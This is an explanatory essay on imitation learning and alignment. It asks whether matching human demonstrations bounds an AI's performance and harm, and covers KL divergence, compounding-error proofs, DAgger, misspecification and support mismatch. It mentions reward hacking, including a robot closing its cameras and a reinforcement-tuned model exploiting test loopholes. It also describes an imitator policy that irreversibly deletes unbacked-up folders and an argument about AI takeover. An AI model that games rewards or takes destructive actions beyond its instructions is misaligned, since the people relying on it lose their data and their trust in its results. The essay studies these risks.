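# Is matching human demonstrations a ceiling or a floor for alignment?

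## What it means to match human demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns a task from records of someone performing it. Engineers have applied it to driving, helicopter flight and robotics. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also learn to write this way, by learning to continue a text as its author did. Showing a behavior is often easier than defining a score for it, as Foster, Block and Misra point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), and this is much of the method's appeal.

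In AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, imitation is seen as both a limit and a protection. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, states that a perfect imitator matches its demonstrators but does not surpass them. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a performance "ceiling" set by the quality of the demonstrations and warns that imitators also copy an expert's mistakes. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept extinction, so a model that took control and caused extinction would clearly be a bad imitation. Both the limit and the protection arise because the model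 behaves like the humans it imitates, and their strength depends on how one measures that similarity.

### Demonstrators, policies and two ways of training

The demonstrator is the person or group whose behavior the model copies. The demonstrator need not be skilled, and Foster and colleagues stress that theirs can follow any policy, not just an optimal one. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Human demonstrators also have a policy, although nobody can write it out. Different people, or one person on different days, would answer the same question differently, each answer with some frequency. An imitator is a model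 trained to reproduce those frequencies.

Supervised fine-tuning is the usual way to train one. A developer takes a model that has already learned to predict large amounts of text, collects prompts with responses from demonstrators, and adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and in robotics the same procedure goes by the name of behavior cloning. Write h(y|x) for the probability that the demonstrators answer prompt x with response y, and m(y|x) for the model's probability. For each prompt the expected loss is

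loss = −Σ h(y|x) ln m(y|x) = KL(h‖m) + entropy of h,

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The entropy measures how varied the human answers are, and training cannot change it. What training can reduce is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(h‖m) = Σ h ln(h/m), which is zero only when the two distributions agree. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, and Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, both set out this equivalence. The order of the two distributions matters. With the humans first, the quantity is the forward KL, and this is what fine-tuning minimizes. With the model first, KL(m‖h), it is the reverse KL. The formula has an awkward practical consequence: nobody knows the entropy of human answers, so a developer cannot tell from the loss alone how much of it comes from poor imitation and how much from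 human variety.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations to copy. The model produces its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in its early InstructGPT models. Contractors wrote demonstrations for the fine-tuning and then ranked alternative outputs. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. The penalty, averaged over the language model's own outputs, is a reverse KL divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models of the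 time as reinforcement learners kept close to a purely predictive policy.

Such a penalty guards against reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines this as a shift toward outputs that increase the reward, a stand-in for what the designers want, while performance on the true objective gets worse. In a standard example, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its cameras. A perfect imitator would hack a reward only as often as its demonstrators do, but reinforcement learning has no such limit built in. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a sibling tuned by reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. This suggests that reinforcement learning can increase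 reward hacking, though it is one test on one family of models.

### Floors, ceilings and whose behavior sets them

Performance here means expected reward, the average of a score such as 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. A performance floor is a guarantee that the imitator's expected reward is at most a stated margin below the demonstrators'. A performance ceiling limits it to at most a stated margin above theirs.

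Safety needs its own definitions because it depends on how often particular harmful acts occur, which an average can hide. A safety floor guarantees that the imitator commits such acts no more often than the demonstrators, up to a margin. A safety ceiling means that it commits them at least as often, up to a margin, so human faults carry over.

Theorists usually compare an agent with the best possible one, but a shortfall on that scale may be harmless or disastrous. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two other reference points: the value attained if nobody deploys the agent, and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is typically far worse. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the first. A catastrophe is well on the way to the second, where the benefits of past human activity have been lost.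 Human demonstrators are a lower standard than an optimal agent, but a gap in average reward between them and an imitator still doesn't show whether the shortfall is harmless or disastrous.

The standard also depends on which humans give the demonstrations. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a pool of people teaches the model the pool's average policy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that if every demonstrator is equally likely to answer each prompt, an exact imitator never beats the best of them. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the imitator's reward is the mean of the individual rewards, which cannot exceed the largest. For example, if three people succeed 95%, 90% and 85% of the time, their imitator succeeds 90% of the time. Their average is therefore both a floor and a ceiling for the imitator, five points below the best demonstrator.

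Averaging also affects safety. Suppose 99 of 100 demonstrators never commit some harmful act and the last commits it once in 100 tries. Their average rate is one in 10,000, although no individual demonstrator has that rate. Developers can raise the standard by choosing whom to copy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognized potentially harmful outputs. These contractors may set a higher floor than the general public, whose writing makes up much of the earlier training data.

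Sometimes a model writes the demonstrations. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a recent language model, describes a fine-tuning corpus built mainly from existing datasets, with synthetically generated examples added. When another model wrote the demonstrations, any guarantee is about that model's conduct, and it applies to human conduct only to the extent that the model behaves like humans.

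### A bound that holds in both directions

A short calculation connects closeness of behavior to floors and ceilings. Let t be a course of action, meaning one complete sequence of situations and actions in a task. Let H(t) be its probability when the humans perform the task and M(t) its probability when the imitator does. The total variation distance d between H and M is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of courses under H and under M. This difference is largest for the set A of all courses that the humans follow more often than the imitator does, so the differences H(t) − M(t) over A add up to d. Since H and M each sum to one, the imitator's total probability outside A is exactly d higher than the humans'.

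Now let the total reward G(t) always lie between a lowest value L and L + R. Writing J for expected reward,

J(H) − J(M) = Σ (H(t) − M(t)) · (G(t) − L).

Subtracting L changes nothing, because the differences H − M sum to zero. Inside A, each term is at most R times the difference in probability, which gives R·d in total. Outside A, no term is positive. The humans' lead is therefore at most R·d. Exchanging the roles of H and M puts the same limit on the imitator's lead:

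|J(M) − J(H)| ≤ R·d.

Foster and colleagues regard a bound of this kind as trivial beside the sharper ones that they prove. It is still a strong statement, since it holds for every reward with range R, including rewards that nobody has thought of measuring. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the implication also runs backwards: an imitator that comes within ε of its expert on every reward between 0 and 1 is within ε of the expert in total variation. (His version of the forward direction carries a factor of 2, which the argument above removes.)

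When d is zero, the imitator performs exactly as well as its demonstrators and does exactly as much harm. Exact matching is therefore both a floor and a ceiling for performance and safety, over the mix of situations in which the match holds. To outperform its demonstrators on average, an imitator has to act differently from them in some situations.

### Ninety percent success and one harm in 10,000

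Real imitators don't match humans exactly. Suppose d is 0.02 and the humans succeed at a task 90% of the time. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so R is 1 and the imitator succeeds between 88% and 92% of the time, which is a tight guarantee for most purposes.

Suppose also that the humans commit some harmful act once in 10,000 tries (0.01%). The same d allows the imitator to commit it up to 2.01% of the time, about 200 times as often, or never. So for rare harm, the guarantee is nearly useless as either a floor or a ceiling.

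The bound is still of little use if the reward counts the harm. If the act offsets 1,000 successes, R grows to 1,001 and R·d to about 20. The humans then average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per task. An imitator that turns two percentage points of successes into harmful acts averages about −19.2, which is within the bound. Within the same distance, an imitator could gain at most 0.12 over the humans, by eliminating the harm and some of the failures.

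The demonstrations may provide little evidence about an act this rare. InstructGPT's fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts. With one response per prompt, a set of that size would contain the act 1.3 times on average, and 27% of such sets would not contain it.

### Why the direction of the divergence matters

Fine-tuning reduces the forward KL and does not measure d, so what matters is how much a rise in harm increases the forward KL. The table shows how much several changes add to it, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In each row, the probability of one act changes and everything else keeps its relative proportions, which gives the smallest increase that the change allows.

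| Change | Humans | Imitator | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare harm becomes common | 0.01% | 2% | 0.020 | 0.086 |
| A much rarer harm becomes as common | 0.0001% | 2% | 0.020 | 0.178 |
| A harm that no human commits appears | 0% | 2% | 0.020 | infinite |
| A human precaution almost disappears | 2% | 0.01% | 0.086 | 0.020 |

The forward KL is an average over what humans do. When an imitator moves 2% of its probability to a harmful act, everything humans normally do becomes about 2% less probable, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in the loss. The increase would be almost the same if the 2% had gone to a harmless oddity, and it hardly changes as the harmful act becomes rarer among humans. Spread over a 500-token response, it is 0.00004 nats per token. The reverse KL is an average over what the model does, so it penalizes each act by how unlikely a human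 would be to do it, and the penalty grows without limit as the human rate approaches zero. As the last row shows, forward KL is the stricter measure when the model drops something that humans do, including a habit of caution.

A small enough forward KL does limit harm. By Pinsker's inequality, d is at most the square root of half the KL, so a forward KL of 0.0008 nats over whole courses of action guarantees d ≤ 0.02. At that KL, the probability of the harmful act could rise only to about 0.11%, whereas the bound on d alone would allow 2.01%. A rise to 0.11% is still an elevenfold increase, and a KL of 0.0008 nats is hard to achieve over an entire response.

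Switching to reverse KL requires a judgment of how probable the model's own outputs would be for a human, which recorded demonstrations do not provide. It can also slow learning, because reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs and so gives little weight to answers the model almost never gives. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports training a small language model to match a teacher's distribution. On news facts the model did not know beforehand, it reached 38% accuracy with forward KL and 11% with reverse KL.

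### Four kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence can show how closely real imitators match their demonstrators and what happens when they don't. Proofs can establish the exact size of the gap, including how it grows with the length of a task, but only under assumptions, such as that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrators' behavior. Controlled experiments can test whether an imitator does better or worse than people whose skill level the researchers know. They work best where success is easy to score, as in chess, and they need very many trials to detect a harm that occurs once in 10,000.

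Observations of systems trained beyond their demonstrations show what happens once a reward replaces the human target, but developers usually change several things at once, so the cause of a failure is often hard to isolate. Arguments about very capable imitators address harms that nobody can safely test. Cohen and Hutter base their argument on the premise that an advanced imitator will imitate humans well. Because the harms are rare, the imitation must be good even on acts that humans almost never commit, where an average measure of closeness is weakest.

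## Proofs about small errors that add up over long tasks

In a task with many steps, such as driving a car or writing a long program, each action changes the situation that comes next. One mistake can therefore take an imitator into situations its demonstrators never faced. It has no examples to copy there, so it is more likely to make further mistakes. This effect, called compounding error, can make the total loss grow much faster than the length of the task. Below, H stands for the horizon, the number of steps in a task.

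### Loss that grows with the square of the horizon

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves the classical bound. It assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the imitator chooses a different action in a fraction ε of the situations the demonstrator meets. Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Up to its first error, the imitator does exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so the chance of any error in H steps is at most Hε. The total penalty for a run with an error is at most H higher than the demonstrator's, so the expected extra penalty is at most H × Hε = H²ε.

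This is the earlier bound R·d with R equal to H and d at most Hε, so H²ε also limits how far the imitator can outperform the demonstrator. As a floor, it assumes only that the imitator has a low error rate in the situations the demonstrator encounters. It assumes nothing about the environment, so it has to cover the worst case.

Suppose the error rate is 0.001 per step and the task has 1,000 steps. If the first error ruins that step and every later one, a first error at step t ruins 1,001 − t steps. The probability that the first error happens at step t is 0.001 × 0.999^(t−1), so the average loss, summed over all t, is about 368 steps. If each error ruins only the step on which it happens, the average loss is 1 step. In a task of 100 steps, the average losses are 4.9 steps and 0.1 steps. Making the task ten times longer multiplies the loss by about 75 if an error ruins every later step, and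 by 10 if it ruins only its own.

The theorem's limit for 1,000 steps is 1,000, the entire task, so it gives no floor here. A better proof cannot remove the square without further assumptions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each output from the previous one. With an error rate of 0.001 when the previous output is correct, his formula gives about 284 wrong outputs in a sequence of 1,000.

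The chance that a run departs at all from the demonstrator's behavior matters most for safety, because any new harm has to occur in such a run. In this example, that chance is 63% if errors are independent. To keep it below one in 10,000 by this argument, the imitator would need an error rate of one in ten million.

### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

Ross and Bagnell measured errors in the situations the demonstrator reaches, but the imitator has to act in the situations it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), that trains the imitator on those situations too. It begins with ordinary behavior cloning. The new imitator then performs the task, and the demonstrator states the right action for each situation the imitator reaches. The developer adds these answers to the data, trains a new imitator on everything collected so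 far, and repeats the process. In the early rounds the demonstrator can keep control part of the time, because a poor imitator reaches situations that a better one would never see.

Whether this helps depends on how well the demonstrator can recover from a mistake. Let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a car drifts toward the edge of its lane, u is small because a good driver steers back within a few steps, but u may be as large as H if the car drives off a cliff.

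If an imitator errs in a fraction ε of the situations it reaches through its own actions, its expected extra loss is at most uHε. The proof starts with the demonstrator performing every step, then gives the steps to the imitator one at a time, from first to last. Each change adds at most u times the chance of an error at that step, and there are H changes. With 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and u = 1, the loss is at most 1 step. With u = 1,000, it can again be the whole task.

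DAgger's floor is this bound plus a constant. The error rate in the bound is that of the best single policy in the model class across all the situations collected, so the floor is useful only if some policy in the class fits the demonstrator well even in situations that earlier imitators reached by mistake. The proof also needs the demonstrator to take part in a number of rounds that grows in proportion to uH, with unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the basic version needs a number of rounds that grows with u²H², which is on the order of a million for 1,000 steps and u = 1.

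The floor is weakest for irreversible harms, which matter most. A demonstrator can correct an awkward sentence but can't restore a deleted file that had no other copy, so u is large for such acts. Unless training takes place in a simulator, the imitator also has to make its mistakes in the real world before anyone can correct them.

### What no learner can avoid

Even with recorded demonstrations alone, a better algorithm might still have kept error from growing with the square of the task's length. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that the original example leaves this possibility open, because behavior cloning copies the demonstrator in it perfectly after a single demonstration. The example shows how much a given error rate can hurt performance, but not how many demonstrations it takes to reach a lower rate.

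"Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning" proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds for tasks with H steps and a finite number S of possible situations. Given N demonstrations, every learner falls short of the demonstrator's expected total reward by at least on the order of S·H²/N in some task. This holds even if the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner can query the demonstrator while it acts. Plain behavior cloning of a deterministic demonstrator has a shortfall of at most the same order, so no method can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the guarantee for behavior cloning is worse only by a factor of log N.

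This is because some situations never came up during training. The learner has no data on what the demonstrator would do in them or where each action would lead, and in the proof's tasks every such gap greatly hurts performance. DAgger keeps its advantage in tasks where the learner can recover from errors.

The matching upper bound provides a floor, but reaching it takes many demonstrations. With 100 situations and 1,000 steps, limiting the loss to 10 steps takes about 10 million demonstrations, leaving out constant factors. If the learner knows in advance how the environment responds to each action and the demonstrator is deterministic, an algorithm from Rajaraman and colleagues would need roughly 300,000. It copies the demonstrator wherever it has a recorded action, and elsewhere chooses actions that keep its overall pattern of behavior close to the recorded one.

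This result depends heavily on the assumption that the demonstrator may follow a different rule at every step, and that the learner can infer nothing about one situation from what it sees in another. Neural networks are useful because they generalize, so the result is different for them.

### Counting runs instead of steps

An error rate of 0.001 can mean that errors are scattered, so that 63% of runs of 1,000 steps contain at least one. It can also mean that one run in 1,000 is wrong from beginning to end and the rest contain no errors. In the second case, the average loss is 1 step per run, even if no error is recoverable. The classical argument multiplies the error rate by H because it has to allow for scattered errors. Foster and colleagues avoid this multiplication by bounding the share of runs that contain any error.

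The method is behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, as in fine-tuning. The environment's response to an action doesn't depend on the policy that chose it, so the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable also makes the recorded runs most probable. Standard results for maximum likelihood then limit the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√P − √Q)², between the demonstrator's distribution over runs, P, and the imitator's, Q. With n demonstrations, this squared distance is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent.

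The second half of the proof turns this distance into performance. Consider the probability that the imitator would disagree with the demonstrator somewhere along a run. For a deterministic demonstrator it doesn't matter whose run one follows, because the two are identical up to the first disagreement. The switch from the demonstrator's situations to the imitator's, which cost a factor of H in the classical argument, is free. The probability of any disagreement is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, and a run with a disagreement loses at most R, the range of the total reward. Altogether,

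J(demonstrator) − J(imitator) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The bound does not depend on H, the number of steps in the task. Suppose that the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, that the model can represent a million policies, and that δ is 0.05. Then 14,000 demonstrations guarantee a success rate at most one percentage point below the demonstrator's, whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000. If the demonstrator never commits some harmful act, 1.4 million demonstrations guarantee that the imitator commits it in at most one run in 10,000. The same probability of disagreement also limits how far the imitator can outperform the demonstrator, so the result is a ceiling as well as a floor.

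The floor rests on several assumptions:

- Some available policy reproduces the demonstrator exactly. Theorists call this realizability.
- The demonstrator is deterministic.
- The range of the total reward stays fixed as the task gets longer. If every step earns up to 1, then R = H and the possible loss grows in proportion to H, though its share of the total does not.
- The number of policies does not grow with H.

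Parameter sharing keeps ln|Π| from growing with H. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, uses the same parameters to choose every token, so a longer text adds no parameters to learn. If each step had its own parameters, ln|Π| would grow in proportion to H, and with a reward at every step the loss would again grow with H², in agreement with Rajaraman and colleagues.

The theorem shows that task length alone need not make imitation fail, but the size of the bound is less reassuring. For linear policies, the number of parameters replaces the logarithm in the bound, up to smaller factors. If a similar count applied to a language model with billions of parameters, InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations would be too few for the bound to guarantee anything.

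This result also limits how much DAgger can improve on behavior cloning. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two situations, two actions and full recoverability (u = 1) in which every method, with or without queries, loses at least on the order of H/n. So if parameters are shared and some policy fits exactly, no interactive method improves on behavior cloning in general. Interaction can still help in particular cases. In one of their two-step examples, the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern, and a simple second action makes up for any deviation. Behavior cloning has to learn the pattern, but DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction after a few runs.

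### Demonstrators who vary

Humans are not deterministic. Two runs by the same person will differ somewhere, so counting any disagreement as a failure would condemn even a perfect imitator. For such demonstrators, Foster and colleagues prove a bound with two terms. Leaving out constants, it is

√(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + R ln(n) · ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The new quantity σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect their expected reward. It never exceeds the variance of the total reward, which is at most R². With a fixed R and shared parameters, the bound still doesn't depend on H. But its first term shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

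If people word their answers differently but all the wordings are equally good, σ² is zero by definition and the fast rate returns. If some answers are good and others bad, σ² is large, and with a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss can grow with H². Foster and colleagues prove that no method avoids this in the worst case, even one that can query the demonstrator. The growth is linear again if no single action changes the expected total reward by more than a constant, a condition much like recoverability.

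Rare harm is a favorable case. Suppose a run gets a reward of 0 if it contains a certain harmful act and 1 otherwise. If humans commit the act in one run in 10,000, the variance is about 0.0001 and the first term is small. With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and hidden constants of 1, about 3.3 million demonstrations would keep the imitator's rate to at most twice the human rate. That is far more than OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, but it does provide a safety floor. A bound on total variation distance alone would require more than a billion demonstrations under the same assumptions.

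### Tests with matched networks

Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction about length in four environments. The demonstrators were neural networks, and the imitators started from random parameters but had the same architecture, so realizability held by design.

The researchers compared an imitator with its demonstrator in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure earns rewards for walking, and in the Atari game Beamrider, where the player earns them by destroying enemies. They made the demonstrator deterministic, scaled its average reward to 1 and varied the task length from 50 to 500 steps. The gap between the imitator's reward and the demonstrator's hardly depended on task length in Walker2d. It shrank slightly on longer tasks in Beamrider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data.

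The results in the other two environments were less clear-cut. In a simple driving game, performance got slightly worse as the course got longer. In the other, a small version of the language model GPT-2 had to close a sequence of brackets in the correct order, and it failed more often on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy, which is harder to learn. A rough measure of the demonstrator network's complexity rose with length in both environments, and much more for the brackets than for the driving game. That fits the theory, but it also makes horizon-free imitation less promising for long human tasks, which are often harder as well as longer.

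### When no available policy fits the demonstrator

Realizability held in these tests because the researchers controlled both the demonstrator and the learner. It is doubtful for human demonstrators, because a model of limited size may be unable to represent everything people write, and people often act on information that the record leaves out.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines this case of misspecification. Ideally, training on unlimited data would find a model about as close to the demonstrators, in squared Hellinger distance, as the best available model. In some cases, next-token prediction with the logarithmic loss instead finds a model whose squared distance is about H times as large, up to the distance at which the model's distribution and the demonstrators' have little in common.

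The floor is correspondingly weaker, because the bound on the total variation distance grows with the square root of the amplification factor. If the best available model is guaranteed a success rate within one percentage point of the demonstrators' and H is 1,000, the trained model may be guaranteed only to come within about 32 points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Even this limited guarantee assumes that no available model makes a demonstrator's token too improbable. The logarithmic loss is infinite for a model that gives zero probability to even one recorded token, so training rejects that model however good it is otherwise. Mixing the demonstrator's own probabilities into the loss solves this if the demonstrator is another language model, but nobody can observe a human's probabilities.

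Rohatgi and colleagues then looked for a way around the factor of H:

- A different estimator, which compares every candidate model with every other on whole sequences, keeps the amplification constant. The search it requires is impractical for large models.
- Methods that fit one step at a time cannot avoid a factor of order H in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof uses models without parameter sharing.
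- For a simple class of models that choose tokens by a linear score, no efficient algorithm can make the factor nearly constant, under a standard cryptographic assumption. If there are only two tokens, efficient algorithms can divide H by any fixed number.

The second result has a weakness, which they acknowledge. In the task that proves it, the best model's squared distance from the demonstrators is 2 to the power −H, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps this is about one in a million, and twenty times that is still negligible. The result rules out a general proof of a better bound, but it doesn't show that practical losses must be large.

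*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026), a later analysis, removes the factor of H by measuring error as the forward KL divergence over whole sequences, the quantity that next-token training minimizes. With enough data, the trained model's divergence is at most a constant times that of the best available model, at any sequence length. The proof uses the fact that the KL divergence of a sequence is exactly the sum of the divergences at its steps, averaged over the demonstrators' own text. Squared Hellinger distance has no such exact rule, and adding it up step by step can overstate the total by a factor of H. Xu and colleagues therefore attribute the amplification to the metric. They too assume that no available model gives a demonstrator's token too low a probability.

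The two results do not conflict, because they compare the same trained model with different models. A model can behave almost exactly like the demonstrators in nearly all cases and still have a large KL divergence from them, because it assigns extremely low probability to a few things they do. Such a model would give a good performance floor, but training on the logarithmic loss does not select it, and a comparison in KL does not count this as a failure.

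Task length also matters through the best achievable divergence, which adds up over the steps. Suppose the best model's divergence from the demonstrators is 0.00001 nats per token. By Pinsker's inequality, its success rate is within about 7 percentage points of theirs over 1,000 tokens, and within about 14 points over 4,000. Xu and colleagues also show that the part of the divergence due to limited data must grow in proportion to H/n. They consider it better for the horizon to affect this part than the best achievable divergence, because more demonstrations can reduce only this part.

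Experiments on simulated robots suggest that misfit is the larger problem. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained demonstrators that could read the full state of the simulation, including speeds that a single image does not reveal. Their imitators saw only the last three observations, so they probably could not copy the demonstrators exactly. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps in three walking and running tasks, and scaled the rewards so that length alone would not change the result. Behavior cloning's shortfall grew strongly with the horizon. DAgger's grew less, probably because its imitators had learned to recover from errors.

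Foster and colleagues had found that errors grew little in similar tasks where the model could copy the demonstrator exactly. Song and colleagues conclude from this contrast that misspecification may be a more fundamental source of compounding errors than a shortage of demonstrations. The two studies used different tasks and training details, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Their theory shows how hidden information can do this. Suppose each observation is misleading with probability δ, and the environment changes so randomly that earlier observations don't help. Then in some tasks every imitator, whatever its memory, differs from the demonstrator by a total variation distance of at least the order of δH, until δH reaches a constant. In a predictable environment, the imitator can work out the true state from past observations, and a variant of DAgger with a long enough memory loses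 only on the order of δ. In practice, the best demonstrator to copy may be one that relies less on what the imitator can't see. In a noisy environment, Song and colleagues got better imitators from demonstrators trained with more noise than the environment had.

### Actions on a continuous scale

All the floors so far require that the imitator can choose exactly the same action as the demonstrator. An imitator can match a token exactly, but it will almost never match a steering angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple example. From n exact samples of an unknown function that never changes too steeply, a learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n, yet the chance that its estimate is exactly right at a new point can be zero. In the earlier proofs, any inexact match is an error, so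 such an imitator errs at every step and the proofs guarantee nothing about it.

The effect of small deviations depends on the physical system. Simchowitz and colleagues studied a smooth, deterministic demonstrator in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the demonstrator is in control and when nobody is. Even under these seemingly harmless conditions, in some tasks a smooth, deterministic imitator can match the demonstrator closely on the recorded situations and still have an error in operation that is larger by a factor that grows as 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. It stops growing at a level that depends on how smooth the imitator is.

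The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other, and the learner can't tell from the recorded data which system is real. Both systems would be stable if the learner did nothing, but that would be a poor imitation. Any smooth policy that imitates well destabilizes one of the systems, and small errors then multiply at each step. The result holds for every way of learning from the recorded data, including methods that are given the reward.

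The exponential growth in error does not apply when the actions are tokens, because the classical argument still caps the loss at H²ε for a task of H steps with error rate ε per step. Rounding continuous actions to a grid does not guarantee the same protection, since the rounding error can itself grow exponentially. But error does not grow this way in every continuous task, and Foster and colleagues saw no growth with task length in Walker2d.

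The construction no longer works after several changes to the imitator. For example, the imitator can commit to a short sequence of actions at a time (action chunking), or use a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise and can vary its randomness with the situation. In a simulation of the difficult system, plain behavior cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy drifted less, and adding action chunking reduced the drift further. All three still ended up further from the demonstrator's path than a policy that did nothing.

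If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out exponentially growing error. With better data, simple behavior cloning has a guaranteed performance floor, and its errors compound only to a limited extent. This guarantee holds when the demonstrator stabilizes the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, because the recordings then show how the demonstrator responds to small deviations.

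## Proofs and thought experiments about what demonstrations leave out

Demonstrations record what people did in the situations they encountered, with the abilities and knowledge they had. A deployed imitator may encounter other situations, lack some of those abilities, or see less than the demonstrators saw. Theorists use the term "support mismatch" for a gap between what the demonstrators do or encounter and what the imitator can do or will encounter. (The support of a distribution is everything it gives a probability above zero.) More demonstrations of the same kind often can't close such a gap, and the training loss may not reveal it.

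### Two policies with the same training loss

Suppose a company trains a model on records of an employee who deletes old folders on request. The employee always checks for a backup first, and would ask before deleting a folder without one. Every folder in the records had a backup. Policy A does what the employee would do. Policy B also checks, but deletes the folder whatever the check shows. Both policies give every recorded action a probability of 1, so both have zero training loss, even though A would ask about a folder without a backup and B would delete it.

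The same construction works for any set of demonstrations. If a policy fits the demonstrations perfectly, we can change its actions in any way in situations they don't contain, and the loss will stay at zero because it counts only recorded situations. Further demonstrations can distinguish the changed policy from the original only if they include a situation where the two act differently.

The difference matters only when the imitator leaves the situations that the demonstrators faced, which can happen because of an error, an unusual request or a change in the environment. If 1% of folders in deployment have no backup, policy B destroys the only copy of a folder in 1% of tasks, and policy A never does. The total variation distance from the employee's behavior is then 0.01 for B and zero for A, even though both policies have the same loss.

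*CIVIL* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from images, gives a physical example. A person teaches a robot to make coffee, and the cup is always next to a bowl. A policy that infers the cup's position from the bowl succeeds in every demonstration, as does one that locates the cup directly. The policy that relies on the bowl would presumably reach for the wrong place if someone moved the bowl.

The learning algorithm determines which of these policies is learned, for example through a tendency toward simple solutions. Cohen and colleagues use a precise version of this point in their paper on keeping language models close to a predictive policy. A Bayesian imitator starts with a weight for every candidate policy and multiplies it by the probability that the policy gave to each observed action. Two policies that have agreed so far therefore keep their initial ratio of weights. Suppose each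 extra bit of program length halves the starting weight, and the exception for missing backups takes 20 bits. Policy B needs no exception, so it has about a million times the weight of policy A, and no number of demonstrations with backups will change that. New situations also keep arising, and Cohen and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

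### When more demonstrations are enough

Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the imitator reaches by its own actions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) divides it into three regimes.

In the "easy" regime, some available policy reproduces the demonstrator exactly. More data is then enough, because the error rate can fall to zero.

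In the "Goldilocks" regime, no available policy fits exactly, so some error rate ε remains however much data the developer collects. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that a better algorithm or more computation cannot remove this error either. But the demonstrator sometimes visits every situation that the imitator will visit. If the imitator visits no situation more than C times as often as the demonstrator does, its error rate in its own situations is at most Cε. Over H steps, behavior cloning then loses at most HCuε or H²ε, whichever is smaller, where u is again the largest loss from one error if the demonstrator takes over right afterwards. With 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.001, u = 1 and C = 20, the limit is 20 steps instead of 1,000.

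A simulator can lower the limit further without new demonstrations. The developer uses it to see which situations the imitator reaches, then gives more weight to recorded actions from those situations. If the weighted error rate is also 0.001 and the weights are accurate, the limit falls to 1 step.

In the "hard" regime, the imitator also reaches situations that the demonstrator never visits, so C is infinite and there are no recorded actions from those situations to reweight. The demonstrator has to show what to do in the situations the imitator reaches, as in DAgger. Many dangerous situations probably fall in or near this regime. If careful drivers skid on one trip in a million and their imitator skids on one in a hundred, C is at least 10,000.

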